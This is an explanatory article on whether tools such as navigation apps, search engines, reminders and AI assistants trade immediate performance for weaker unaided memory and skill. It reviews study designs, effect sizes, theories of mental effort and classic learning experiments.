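# The efficiency-atrophy trade-off: how tools that speed up mental work affect memory, learning and creativity

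## What the trade-off claims and how it can be tested

The efficiency-atrophy trade-off is the claim that tools which improve people's performance now weaken their ability to perform later without those tools. It covers satellite navigation, search engines and AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and it rests on the ordinary idea that people get worse at what they stop doing. For example, a driver who follows a phone's spoken directions to work every morning arrives on time, rarely takes a wrong turn and can think about other things on the way. But if the phone dies halfway, the driver might not know which exit to take, even after two hundred trips.

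A driver who gets lost without a phone's directions may do so for at least three reasons. Someone who has used the phone since moving to the city may never have learned the route. Someone who made deliveries from memory for ten years before using the phone may have lost some of that ability. And someone with a poor sense of direction may have bought the phone for that reason. Only in the second case would the phone have caused a loss of skill, but much of the evidence on the trade-off can't be used to distinguish between the three.

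### The claim and the review behind it

The name comes from a review of March 2026. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, wrote of an "efficiency-atrophy paradox", in which digital tools improve short-term performance at a possible cost to what people can do unaided in the long run. ("Trade-off" is the plainer word, since there is nothing paradoxical about paying later for speed now.)

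Their version of the claim has four parts. Navigation and search aids weaken retention, meaning what a person can still recall or do after a delay. AI tutors let learners skip the struggle that consolidates a skill. Generative tools, which produce text or images on request, make people more fluent but their work less diverse. Finally, habitual cognitive offloading, which they link to the brain's tendency to save energy, leads to disuse atrophy. Cognitive offloading, or offloading for short, means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work a task needs. Disuse atrophy means that the brain tissue or circuits behind an ability weaken because the ability isn't exercised, which no test of skill can establish by itself.

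Some of the four parts could be true while others are false. For instance, diversity is a property of a group, so every writer in a class might produce a better story with AI while the stories grow more alike, even if no writer loses any ability. The passage that sets out the four parts cites no studies, so support for them has to come from elsewhere in the review or from outside it.

Žnidarič and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the published research on a subject without pooling the results into one estimate. They started from 13 earlier reviews, followed the citations to and from them in a large index of academic papers, and repeated the process with each new batch until they found nothing new. They searched separately for AI papers published since 2023. In the main text they report 565 empirical papers on older technologies and 22 on AI, but in the appendices and a later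 version they give 563 and 21.

The review included only papers that dealt at least partly with harm. It calls this extreme-case sampling and acknowledges that the method "precludes a claim about net effects". A study that found only benefits from search engines would have been excluded, whatever its quality. The review also did not grade the quality of the studies or extract the size of the effects. Its 565 papers therefore cannot be counted as 565 findings in support of the trade-off, especially as many of them concern distraction by smartphones, social media and multitasking, which is a different problem from handing work to a tool.

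There is much less evidence for the AI part of the argument, which Žnidarič and colleagues themselves call preliminary. They dropped 242 of 329 candidate papers, mainly because the papers gave no empirical justification for the harm they described or repeated earlier work. All the remaining empirical AI studies measured people on a single occasion, and only two also had parts that ran for weeks. Most were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different people at one moment. Samples of around 100 were typical of the whole collection, and the AI studies relied heavily on self-reports. A claim about long-term decline needs measurements of the same people over time, which these studies mostly lack.

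### Three comparisons

Testing the claim starts with separating assisted performance, which is how well someone does with the tool, from unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does after it is gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses *Y* for the immediate output, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ for unassisted ability before and after a period of use. According to the trade-off, *Y* is higher and *K*₁ is lower, but testing this requires specifying what *K*₁ is compared with.

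Researchers make three comparisons. They compare people using the tool with a control group without it during the task (the *during* comparison). They compare the same two groups again when nobody has the tool (the *afterwards* comparison). They also compare people's unassisted scores with their own earlier unassisted scores, *K*₁ with *K*₀ (the *before-and-after* comparison).

The scores below are invented, on a test out of 100. In each case the control group did the same work without the tool.

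| Case | Group | Alone, at the start | During the task | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Tool | 40 | 80 | 48 |
| Beginners | Control | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Daily practitioners | Tool | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| Daily practitioners | Control | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Occasional practitioners | Tool | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| Occasional practitioners | Control | 80 | 74 | 70 |

The tool group scored higher in all three comparisons made during tool use, by 25, 12 and 18 points, but nobody could predict the later results from those margins.

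Among the beginners, the tool users end on 48 and the controls on 60. Neither group gets worse, and the tool users gain 8 points, but they miss the further 12 that unaided practice would have brought. This is *forgone learning*, the skill a person would have gained by practising without the tool but did not. Detecting it requires comparing the two groups afterwards, because a teacher who looked only at the tool users' own progress would see improvement.

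The scores of the daily practitioners who used the tool fell from 80 to 70, while their controls' scores held steady. This is *skill loss*, a fall below a level the person had already reached. Comparing only the final scores gives a gap of 10 points, close to the beginners' gap of 12, so the starting scores are needed to tell the two cases apart.

Among the occasional practitioners, the tool group has the same scores as the daily practitioners' tool group, but here the tool did no harm. The controls also dropped by 10 points, so ordinary forgetting explains the whole fall. Evidence that a tool caused skill loss therefore has to include both a fall below people's own earlier level and a control group that fell less or not at all.

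Losing a skill and never learning it call for different responses. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines de-skilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had and calls it a "retrospective" harm. In principle, it is the easiest kind to fix, by bringing back the practice that the tool displaced, and the easiest to notice, because earlier assessments recorded the competence. Forgone learning leaves no such record, since a student who never learned to build an argument has no earlier, higher score for comparison. Žnidarič and colleagues similarly distinguish adults who lose skills from young people who never acquire them.

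### How studies mix them up

The most common mistake is to treat a comparison made while people use a tool as if it were made afterwards, when they work without it. Fan cites a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Deng and colleagues, which found a large average gain in students' performance from ChatGPT. But *The Wrong Test* (2026) highlights a problem that Deng and colleagues flagged in their own data. Of the 51 studies behind the estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. For most of the studies, then, nobody can tell whether the scores measure what students can do alone or with ChatGPT.

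*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with an AI they could ask for help, then alone again. Among those who asked for help, the middle-phase score overestimated the later solo score by 0.22 correct items a minute. Among those who never asked, it underestimated the later score by 0.15, since they were still improving. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for the others.

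Even a proper comparison made after people have used a tool depends on when they are tested. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that one classroom experiment gave its unaided exam minutes after practice, in the same session and with paired problems, so it measured very short-term performance and not retention. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave participants a follow-up exercise without AI straight after the main task. Some of the gains survived, with no sign of harm among either more or less educated people. The paper says the gains "carry over" but avoids the word "learning", because the follow-up was immediate and did not require a new task with the same underlying skills. The same caution should apply to deficits, since one measured five minutes after practice does not prove lasting damage.

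Before-and-after studies often lack a control group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses work by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, measured right after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. No group worked without AI over the same weeks, so harder items or boredom could explain the decline. The best-known field result, a drop in colonoscopy doctors' unaided detection rates, is open to similar doubts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in important ways.

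Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn these comparisons into formal definitions. They start with the overall effect of a tool at time *t*: the average result of people who have always had it minus the average result of people who never have. They then split it in two:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

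The immediate effect is the tool's effect on someone who first gets it at *t*. The habituation effect is how much that effect changes because people have grown used to the tool. If the tool adds 10 points for first-time users but only 6 for regular users, because regular users have stopped checking its advice, the habituation effect is −4 points. The during comparison can therefore shrink over time even if nobody's solo ability changes.

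For solo ability they define a separate "skilling effect":

skilling effect = (result of people who had the tool until *t* and then lost it) − (result of people who never had it)

A negative value is not enough by itself to show deskilling, although Wang and Baiocchi read it as a sign of it. The beginners in the table have a skilling effect of 48 − 60 = −12, yet none of them lost any skill. The formula expresses the afterwards comparison precisely, but showing a loss also requires a starting score.

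Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all these effects in one trial by randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, receive it at staggered times or give it up at staggered times. Few trials have a similar design. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance in their literature review addressed at all how behaviour changes with repeated use. They write that how to measure deskilling rigorously "remains an open question".

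### Why correlations cannot settle the direction

Suppose a survey finds that the people who use navigation apps most are also the worst at finding their way. The apps may have weakened their skills, or they may use the apps because they were always bad at navigating, which is reverse causation. A third factor, such as having recently moved to a large city, may also produce both. The survey results would look the same in all three cases, and a larger survey couldn't distinguish between them. Žnidarič and colleagues found this problem throughout the research on screens. Children with attention or behaviour difficulties are more likely to be given screens, and lower parental education predicts both more screen time and lower test scores, so adjusting for it often shrinks the apparent harm considerably. Experiments can have the same problem, because random assignment establishes the direction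 of cause only for what the researchers assigned. In the logic-puzzle study, people chose whether to ask the AI, so those who asked may have been slower learners to begin with. Fan raises the same concern about trials that assign access to AI at random but let people use it as they like, since stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations instead of answers.

### What an effect of 0.2 SD means

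Studies in this field use different tests, so researchers usually express results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. On an exam with an average of 60 and an SD of 15, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 points, too small a difference to notice in a friend. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the lower group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the higher group. A random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equal.

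Whether an effect of 0.2 SD counts as small depends on the benchmark. In the late 1960s, the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but he did not base these benchmarks on education studies, as the Center for Global Development has pointed out. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects that are small by Cohen's standards are large compared with what most programmes achieve in the field. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects in randomized education trials with standardized tests were below 0.05 SD. A tool that lowered students' scores on such a test by 0.2 SD would cancel out the gains from a better-than-average school reform.

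A loss of 0.2 SD on a quiz about material from the past hour should worry a school much less than the same loss on a standardized exam, because quiz scores are easier to move. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that a single study session without AI raised students' scores by 1.02 SD, so 0.2 SD is about a fifth of what one session teaches. In the same group, though, students whose college grades were one SD higher scored only about 0.22 SD higher on the test, so 0.2 SD is also roughly the gap between a clearly better student and an average one. The bigger unknown is whether a loss of that size would recur with each new session and add up over a year, which no single-session experiment can show.

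## Why people hand mental work to tools

Whether small losses add up over a year depends partly on how often people use a tool, which depends on why they use it. Žnidarič and colleagues hypothesize that people offload mental work because the brain tends to save energy, an idea called metabolic offloading. Other researchers have measured how much energy thinking takes and found that it is surprisingly little.

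### What thinking costs in energy

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that goal-directed mental work adds only about 5% to the energy the brain already uses. Most of the brain's energy goes to keeping cells alive and ready to fire, and to background activity such as consolidating memories, which continues whether or not a person is working on anything.

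The brain runs on about 17 watts, so a demanding task adds a little under 1 watt, or roughly 0.7 kilocalories an hour. A sugar cube, at about 16 kilocalories, would supply that extra energy for some 22 hours. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), another review, estimates the increase at about 1% of the whole body's energy use at rest. In the laboratory, professional chess players used no significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting, and the review disputes the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments.

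Mental work adds little to the brain's total energy use, partly because other regions become less active when the regions a task needs become more active. Energy use in the task regions can rise by as much as 50%, but it falls elsewhere, especially in the default mode network, which is more active when the mind wanders. The alternative to solving a crossword is usually daydreaming, which also takes energy. So a driver who follows spoken directions and thinks about dinner instead of the route probably saves almost no energy.

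Defenders of the energy account can reply that whole-brain totals miss important differences between regions. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which mental tasks depleted glucose, the brain's main fuel, in particular regions even when blood glucose stayed the same. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report that flies and mice stored long-term memories better when researchers lifted a limit on energy production in memory circuits. This suggests that brains limit their energy use even when food is plentiful and using more would improve performance. But none of these studies compared how much energy people use with and without a tool.

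The idea that people hand mental work to tools to save metabolic energy may be most plausible when they are learning a skill. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* reports that energy use tends to be highest while people learn a completely new skill and can fall back to baseline after training. A beginner might therefore save more energy than an expert by using a tool, but would do so at the stage when practice matters most. Still, a more obvious reason for beginners to use a tool is that it does the task better than they can.

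The efficiency-atrophy trade-off doesn't depend on the energy claim, because a skill can fade from lack of practice whether or not using a tool saves the brain any energy.

### Effort as a missed opportunity

People avoid hard thinking, regardless of how many calories it burns. Psychologists often study this with the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and participants say whether each letter matches the one N steps earlier. This is easy at N = 1, but at N = 3 participants must hold three letters in mind and constantly update them. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much mental effort reduced the value people placed on a payment. The reduction depended on how demanding the task was and how much money was at stake. Otto and colleagues report that people will even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest N-back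 levels, but that neuroscientists don't agree on why mental effort feels unpleasant.

Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed the main rival to the energy account, in which the feeling of effort tracks opportunity cost, the value of the next-best thing a person could be doing with the same mental resources. Someone doing the household accounts can't plan a holiday at the same time, and the more appealing the holiday, the more effort the accounts seem to take. Even without a shortage of energy, one task has to wait if both rely on the same mental processes, because doing them together creates interference.

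The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose two people add up the same column of figures in their heads, one in an empty waiting room and the other beside a phone full of unread messages. The sum should feel equally hard to both if effort tracks energy, since it takes about the same energy in either place. If effort tracks opportunity cost, it should feel harder beside the phone, and that person should reach for a calculator sooner. A missed lunch should matter mainly on the energy account. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort under simulated workday conditions, describes another prediction of the opportunity-cost model, that people working for a fixed reward should tire of a task and put less into it over time, even though they haven't used up any finite resource.

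The energy account has done badly on the sugar test. Psychologists once reported that glucose reversed the mental fatigue caused by demanding tasks, but later researchers could not replicate the effect. There is also a mismatch between when the brain uses more energy and when people complain. Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reconfiguration of functional brain networks and metabolic cost converge during task performance*, found that the link between energy use and brain connections changed substantially when people went from rest to a task, and changed little more when the task got harder. They concluded that leaving the resting state carries most of the metabolic cost. Yet dislike of the N-back task keeps climbing from one level to the next. If people were mainly avoiding energy use, they should object most to starting at all. (The comparison is loose, since it sets brain scans from one task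 beside preferences from another.)

The opportunity-cost account has better support, but it also has a weakness. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which opportunity costs partly explained changes in mental effort, fatigue and boredom. But they also ask why a 3-back task should feel worse than a 2-back task when the alternative, such as daydreaming, is equally attractive in both cases. A supporter can answer that the 3-back leaves less room for daydreaming. This answer works only with a particular definition of opportunity cost, and Otto and colleagues worry that the definition is too flexible.

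Fatigue might also have a biological cause other than running out of energy. Wiehler and colleagues (2022) found that long mental work caused glutamate, a signalling chemical, to build up in the front of the brain, and proposed that tiredness comes from the difficulty of keeping it at safe levels. Opportunity cost is probably the better explanation for everyday offloading, mostly because offloading saves so little energy.

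### How people decide, and why they ask for too much help

Neither theory explains how a person decides whether to write a shopping list. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, argue that metacognition, people's judgements about their own thinking, is central to the decision. In their account, the shopper estimates how well memory and a list would each work, weighs the effort each would take, and chooses. The outcome then affects the next estimate. Because the choice depends on expected rather than actual ability, someone with an excellent memory who doesn't trust it will write everything down.

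In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose well between memory and reminders. Participants had to remember to do something special with certain items on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn the full reward for each item they remembered, or use reminders and earn less per item. Suppose a person remembers 6 of 10 items unaided and all 10 with reminders. If the full reward is 10 points an item, the person earns 60 points from memory. With reminders, the person earns 70 points if each item is worth 7, and 50 if each is worth 5. The two options earn the same at 6 points an item, so the person should use reminders only when they earn more than that. Someone who still picks reminders at 5 points is giving up 10 points to avoid relying on memory.

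Participants showed this *reminder bias*, choosing reminders more often than would have maximised their reward. The bias tended to be larger in those who most underestimated their own memory, and it disappeared when the researchers told participants which option was likely to earn a larger reward.

Low confidence only partly explains why people overuse reminders. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The Effect of Metacognitive Training on Confidence and Strategic Reminder Setting*, trained people to predict their own scores more accurately. The training removed their underconfidence, but they still overused reminders about as much as an untrained group. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020), in *Excessive Use of Reminders*, found that paying people for performance instead of a flat fee reduced the bias toward reminders but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that people also use reminders to avoid the effort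 of remembering. If so, calling their reminder use excessive is slightly unfair, because they gave up points in exchange for an easier task.

### Changing the price of AI help

If people weigh costs this way, making help cheaper should make them ask for more of it. Shang Wu and colleagues tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the experiment in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Each puzzle gave five clues to the correct order of six objects, and solving it earned one point. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group with no AI or to one of two groups that could ask for help in the 20-minute middle phase. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that never made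 a mistake, so differences in the quality of its answers could not affect the results.

| Group | People | Average requests for help | Gain from first to last phase (correct objects a minute) | Time per puzzle in last phase (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | none available | 1.95 | 92 |
| Higher price | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Lower price | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

People who paid the lower price asked for twice as much help, and they gained less than the group without AI. Both differences passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level).

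The differences in speed were clearer. In the last phase, when nobody had help, the lower-price group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group that had never had AI, though they were just as accurate. The higher-price group was no slower than the group without AI. Every group improved over the session, so the experiment offers some evidence that cheap help made people learn less, but no evidence that it made them lose skills.

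Wu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to these groups, but participants chose for themselves whether to ask for help and how long to think first. Of the 82 people with access to the AI, 33 never asked. The researchers also measured the share of time each person spent working alone before asking for help (or before submitting an answer, if they never asked). An extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. After accounting for initial ability, the researchers found essentially no relation between the number of requests and improvement.

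That pattern fits the idea that thinking before asking protects learning. But people who enjoy puzzles may both think for longer and improve faster, and the link between thinking time and improvement became less certain when Wu and colleagues added the price groups to their model. The price effect can't settle the argument about energy either, because people who wanted to save calories and people who wanted to daydream would both buy more help when it got cheaper.

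### Good scores with help, worse scores without it

In a second experiment, people could talk freely with a chatbot. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues had people play Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs and the one with the most discs on the 64-square board wins. One group of 111 people played the end of a game against a computer with help from an AI assistant, then played two similar endings alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move, which it could reveal on request. A comparison group of 100 played all three endings without AI.

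With help, the AI group finished with an average of 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for the comparison group. When both groups played alone afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.25 discs, which could easily be due to chance. On average, using the assistant had no measurable effect on how well people played without it.

Within the AI group, though, players who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it. Among the 97 people who finished every game, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.307, where −1 would mean that the order of the players reversed completely and 0 that the scores were unrelated. The players' conversations may help explain this. Those who more often asked for the next move scored higher with help and lower afterwards. Explaining their own thinking more often was not linked to higher scores with help, but players who did so scored better when they played alone.

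One participant sent "where?" and then "now?" four times, finished the conversation in 68 seconds and narrowly won with 33 discs, but averaged only 24 in the later games. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. This player lost badly with help, finishing with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone. The researchers picked these cases because they were extreme, so the cases illustrate the correlation but don't add evidence for it.

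The comparison group suggests that relying on the AI did not damage people's play, despite the negative correlation. Even the players who most often asked for moves did not do significantly worse alone than people who had never had AI. Only the players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages clearly differed from the comparison group, doing better by 1.78 discs a game. Li and colleagues did not assign anyone to a way of talking to the AI, so those players may have done better because they paid more attention to the board. The researchers found no sign that players' skill before the AI became available explained the result, but their measures of that skill were crude.

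### The proposed loop of dependence

Žnidarič and colleagues describe a "dependency spiral" in which people use a tool, their own ability weakens from disuse, they lose confidence in that ability, and so they use the tool more. If this were true, even a small initial loss of ability could grow. They present the spiral as a finding across the literature, but they cite no study that tracked the whole cycle, and the evidence for the individual steps is uneven.

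The idea that using tools weakens skill has received the most attention. The logic-puzzle experiment gives it limited support, since participants worked more slowly after having easy access to help. The Othello experiment found no harm on average.

The next link in the loop, from weaker skill to lower confidence, looks doubtful. After the final Othello games, which everyone played without AI, people who had used AI earlier rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.51 for those who had never had it, although the two groups scored about the same. Experiments on web search have also found inflated confidence. People who don't notice that their skill has weakened, or who credit themselves with the tool's success, have no reason to lose confidence. They might still overuse the tool, but for some reason other than low confidence.

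Evidence for the last link, from low confidence to more tool use, comes mainly from the reminder experiments. People who underrated their memory used more reminders. But they still did so after their confidence was corrected, so a fall in confidence may not drive heavy use.

There is better evidence that using a tool can lead people to use it more without first weakening their skill or confidence. Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017), in *Using the Internet to Access Information Inflates Future Use*, had one group answer difficult trivia questions with Google and another answer them from memory. Both groups then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Those who had started with Google searched more, and about 30% of them did not try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory. Their memories can hardly have weakened in one session, so the result fits a habit of searching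 better than a decline in memory. It does not show whether the habit lasts beyond the session or whether months of it would weaken people's recall.

Confidence can still fall sharply when failure is obvious. The Othello player who kept asking "now?" rated their success at 6 out of 7 after the game with help and at 1 after the games without it. If the loop holds, this player should have wanted more help. But Li and colleagues did not offer the assistant again, so nobody knows whether the player would have gone back to it or tried to learn the game.

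## How unaided practice builds memory and skill

An Othello player who lets an assistant choose every move still sees the board and places the discs, but skips the thinking in between. Psychologists were studying that kind of thinking long before people could delegate it to a chatbot. Their classic experiments cover three activities that build memory and skill: producing an answer, retrieving something from memory, and making a mistake and then correcting it.

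Two students who both use a tool may lose very different amounts of practice, depending on which steps the tool replaces. Suppose a student writing a letter in French wants to say that the spoon is on the table. Without a tool, the student puts the sentence together, recalls that "spoon" is *cuillère*, writes *le cuillère*, notices that it looks wrong and changes *le* to *la*. A translation app replaces all of these steps. A dictionary supplies the noun but leaves the sentence to the student, and a grammar checker only catches the wrong article.

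### Producing an answer

People remember words better if they produce them than if they read them. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave some students cards showing a word and the first letter of a related word. A student who saw "rapid" and "f", and knew the words were synonyms, would say "fast". Other students saw both words and read them aloud. The clues were so easy that people nearly always came up with the intended word, so everyone had the same words to remember. In all five experiments, people remembered words better when they had produced them.

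In one of the experiments, students went through 66 rhyming pairs, such as "save" and "cave", five times. They produced half of the second words and read the rest. When given the first word and asked for the second, they recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read, averaged over the five rounds. Other students were asked for the first word, which nobody had produced. They recalled 53% of the first words when they had produced the second word and 51% when they had read it. This experiment was too small to prove that the benefit is limited to the produced word, but an earlier one that tested recognition showed the same pattern clearly. Recalling rhymes is very different from writing an essay, but the pattern suggests that writing a careful question for a chatbot does little to help someone remember the answer.

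A gain of seven percentage points is modest, and it may be an overestimate. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) describe the generation effect as robust but found that it looks larger than it is in experiments where the same person produces some words and reads others. One reason may be that people pay less attention to the words they only read.

Slamecka and Graf could not explain the effect. Extra rehearsal was an unlikely cause, because the readers saw the answer from the start and so, if anything, had more time to rehearse it. One possibility they raised is that producing "fast" is itself recall, since the student already knows the word and has to fetch it from memory.

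### Retrieving it from memory

Recalling something makes it easier to remember later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without being told what they had missed. They took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

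In a second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on one passage. Some read it in all four, while others read it in the first and tried to recall it in the other three. (A third group read three times and recalled once, and its scores fell in between.) The table shows the share of the passage that students recalled on the final test.

| What students did | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
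|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then read again | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Read in all four periods | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Read in one period, recalled in three | 71% | not tested | 61% |

Five minutes after studying, students who had reread a passage remembered more of it than students who had practised recalling it, but after two days the rereaders remembered much less. In the second experiment, students who read in every period got through the passage about 14 times, while those who spent three periods recalling it read it only about 3 times. A week later, the recall group remembered about 50% more. Yet before leaving, the students who only read had been more confident, rating how well they would remember the passage in a week at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the recall group.

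When people reread something, as when they look something up, the answer is in view and they don't have to retrieve it from memory, although rereading is not quite offloading.

### Making a mistake and correcting it

Much of the evidence on mistakes comes from research on movement. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) summarises a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter of studies in which a teacher or a machine told learners how far off their attempts were. Almost all the experiments measured people only while they were getting feedback, and more feedback made them more accurate. But a few experiments also tested people on a later day without feedback, and on that test the result reversed. People who had received feedback on only one attempt in ten made larger errors during practice than those who received it every time, but smaller errors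 on the later test.

This led to the *guidance hypothesis*, the idea that constant feedback steers people towards the right movement but that they come to rely on it. If someone always tells a learner that a throw went too far left, the learner never has to work that out from how the throw felt.

The early comparison was not entirely fair because everyone received feedback ten times, so people who got it on one attempt in ten made ten times as many attempts as those who got it on every attempt. Schmidt and Shapiro corrected for this by giving two groups of students 102 attempts each at moving a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds. Students who heard their time after every third attempt improved more slowly than those who heard it every time. Two days later, without feedback, they did slightly better than the other group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

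Delaying the feedback had a larger effect. In another experiment by Schmidt and Shapiro, 72 students made 140 attempts at a movement that was supposed to take one second. They saw a graph of their times after every attempt, or only after each set of 5, 10 or 15. During practice, average errors ranged from 22 milliseconds for students who saw each result at once to 52 for those who waited for 15 attempts. Ten minutes later, with no feedback, the groups did not clearly differ. After two days the order had reversed. Average errors then ranged from about 26 to 51 milliseconds, and the students who had received feedback after every attempt made the largest errors. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) reported the same reversal in a journal article and favoured the guidance hypothesis as the explanation.

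On the delayed test, students who had received frequent feedback also tended to drift further from the target as they went on, while those who had waited for 15 results tended to improve. Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that waiting had forced students to judge their own errors, so they could still correct themselves when the graphs stopped.

Two meta-analyses have since cast doubt on the guidance hypothesis. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 papers and found no significant effect of less frequent feedback, either during practice or later. It also concluded that the studies were far too small. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covered 37 studies with 1,145 people. Less frequent feedback helped by 0.21 SD on delayed tests and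 0.06 SD on immediate ones, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Of the three activities, correcting one's own mistakes therefore has the weakest experimental support, at least in studies of feedback frequency.

Feedback is an imperfect stand-in for a modern tool because it comes after the mistake, whereas spoken directions keep a driver from taking the wrong turn. Physical guidance, which steers the learner's movement directly, is a closer match. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared it with feedback given afterwards and found the poorest retention in people who had often received physical guidance. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that preventing errors may be worse for learning than reporting them too often.

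### When difficulty helps

The experiments on rereading and feedback both show people doing well in practice and badly later. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, draw the general lesson that performance, meaning what a teacher can observe during training, is often a poor guide to learning. They define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill. Pan and Bjork (2020) say that learning should support both retention over weeks, months or years and *transfer*, the ability to use what one has learned in situations unlike the training.

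The difference between immediate performance and lasting learning is separate from the difference between assisted and unassisted performance. Roediger and Karpicke's students took the five-minute test unaided, yet their scores still favored the study method that was less effective in the long run. Researchers who want to measure learning therefore have to test people without the tool and after a delay.

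*Desirable difficulties* are conditions that make practice harder but improve learning, such as having to recall a passage instead of rereading it. People often don't seek them out. Bjork (1999) warns that learners' own performance can mislead them, since training that produces quick improvement may produce poor retention. A student who judges a study method by how easy it feels will probably prefer rereading, and may prefer a chatbot for the same reason.

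Many difficulties aren't desirable, because they make studying harder without improving learning. Even a useful kind of difficulty mostly helps people who can cope with it. In the generation experiments, students typically produced the intended word at least 93% of the time, and Roediger and Karpicke's students could write down about 70% of a passage on their first attempt. Someone who has glanced at one page of Hungarian grammar can recall very little of it, so asking them to write down what they remember won't give them much practice.

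In the 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and colleagues found that beginners in algebra often learned more from studying worked examples, which set out each step of a solution, than from solving similar problems themselves. This is probably because searching for the answer leaves beginners little attention for learning the method. The advantage shrinks as people improve, and it can reverse once they know the steps. A tool that shows full solutions might therefore help students early in a course but hinder them later.

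### What happens when people offload in the laboratory

Unlike the classic experiments, *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) let people choose how much to remember and how much to leave to a device. Participants saw 12 pictures of everyday objects arranged in a grid on a tablet and had to rebuild the arrangement in another window, but they could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several objects before switching windows, or look back constantly and remember almost nothing. Looking back is a simple form of offloading, because participants rely on the screen instead of their memory.

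In the first experiment, half of the 172 students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to look back at the original. Those who didn't have to wait looked back 3.6 times per pattern, compared with 2.3 for the others. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds instead of 55 (not counting the enforced waits). But on a surprise test afterwards, they put 5.9 of the 12 objects in the right places, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

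The students who had to wait might have used the two seconds to rehearse, which would have improved their memory whether or not they offloaded less. So in a third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues controlled offloading directly. They let half of another 172 students look back as they liked and made the rest look back after placing each object. They also warned half of each group that a memory test was coming.

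| Looking back | Warned about the test | Seconds per pattern | Objects later placed correctly (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | No | 43 | 4.7 |
| Free choice | Yes | 45 | 5.2 |
| After every object | No | 35 | 1.8 |
| After every object | Yes | 45 | 4.2 |

The students who had to offload as much as possible remembered much less than anyone else when they were not warned. With a warning, they did almost as well as those who had a choice, although they were somewhat worse at recognising which objects had appeared. The harm from offloading therefore depended heavily on whether people were trying to remember.

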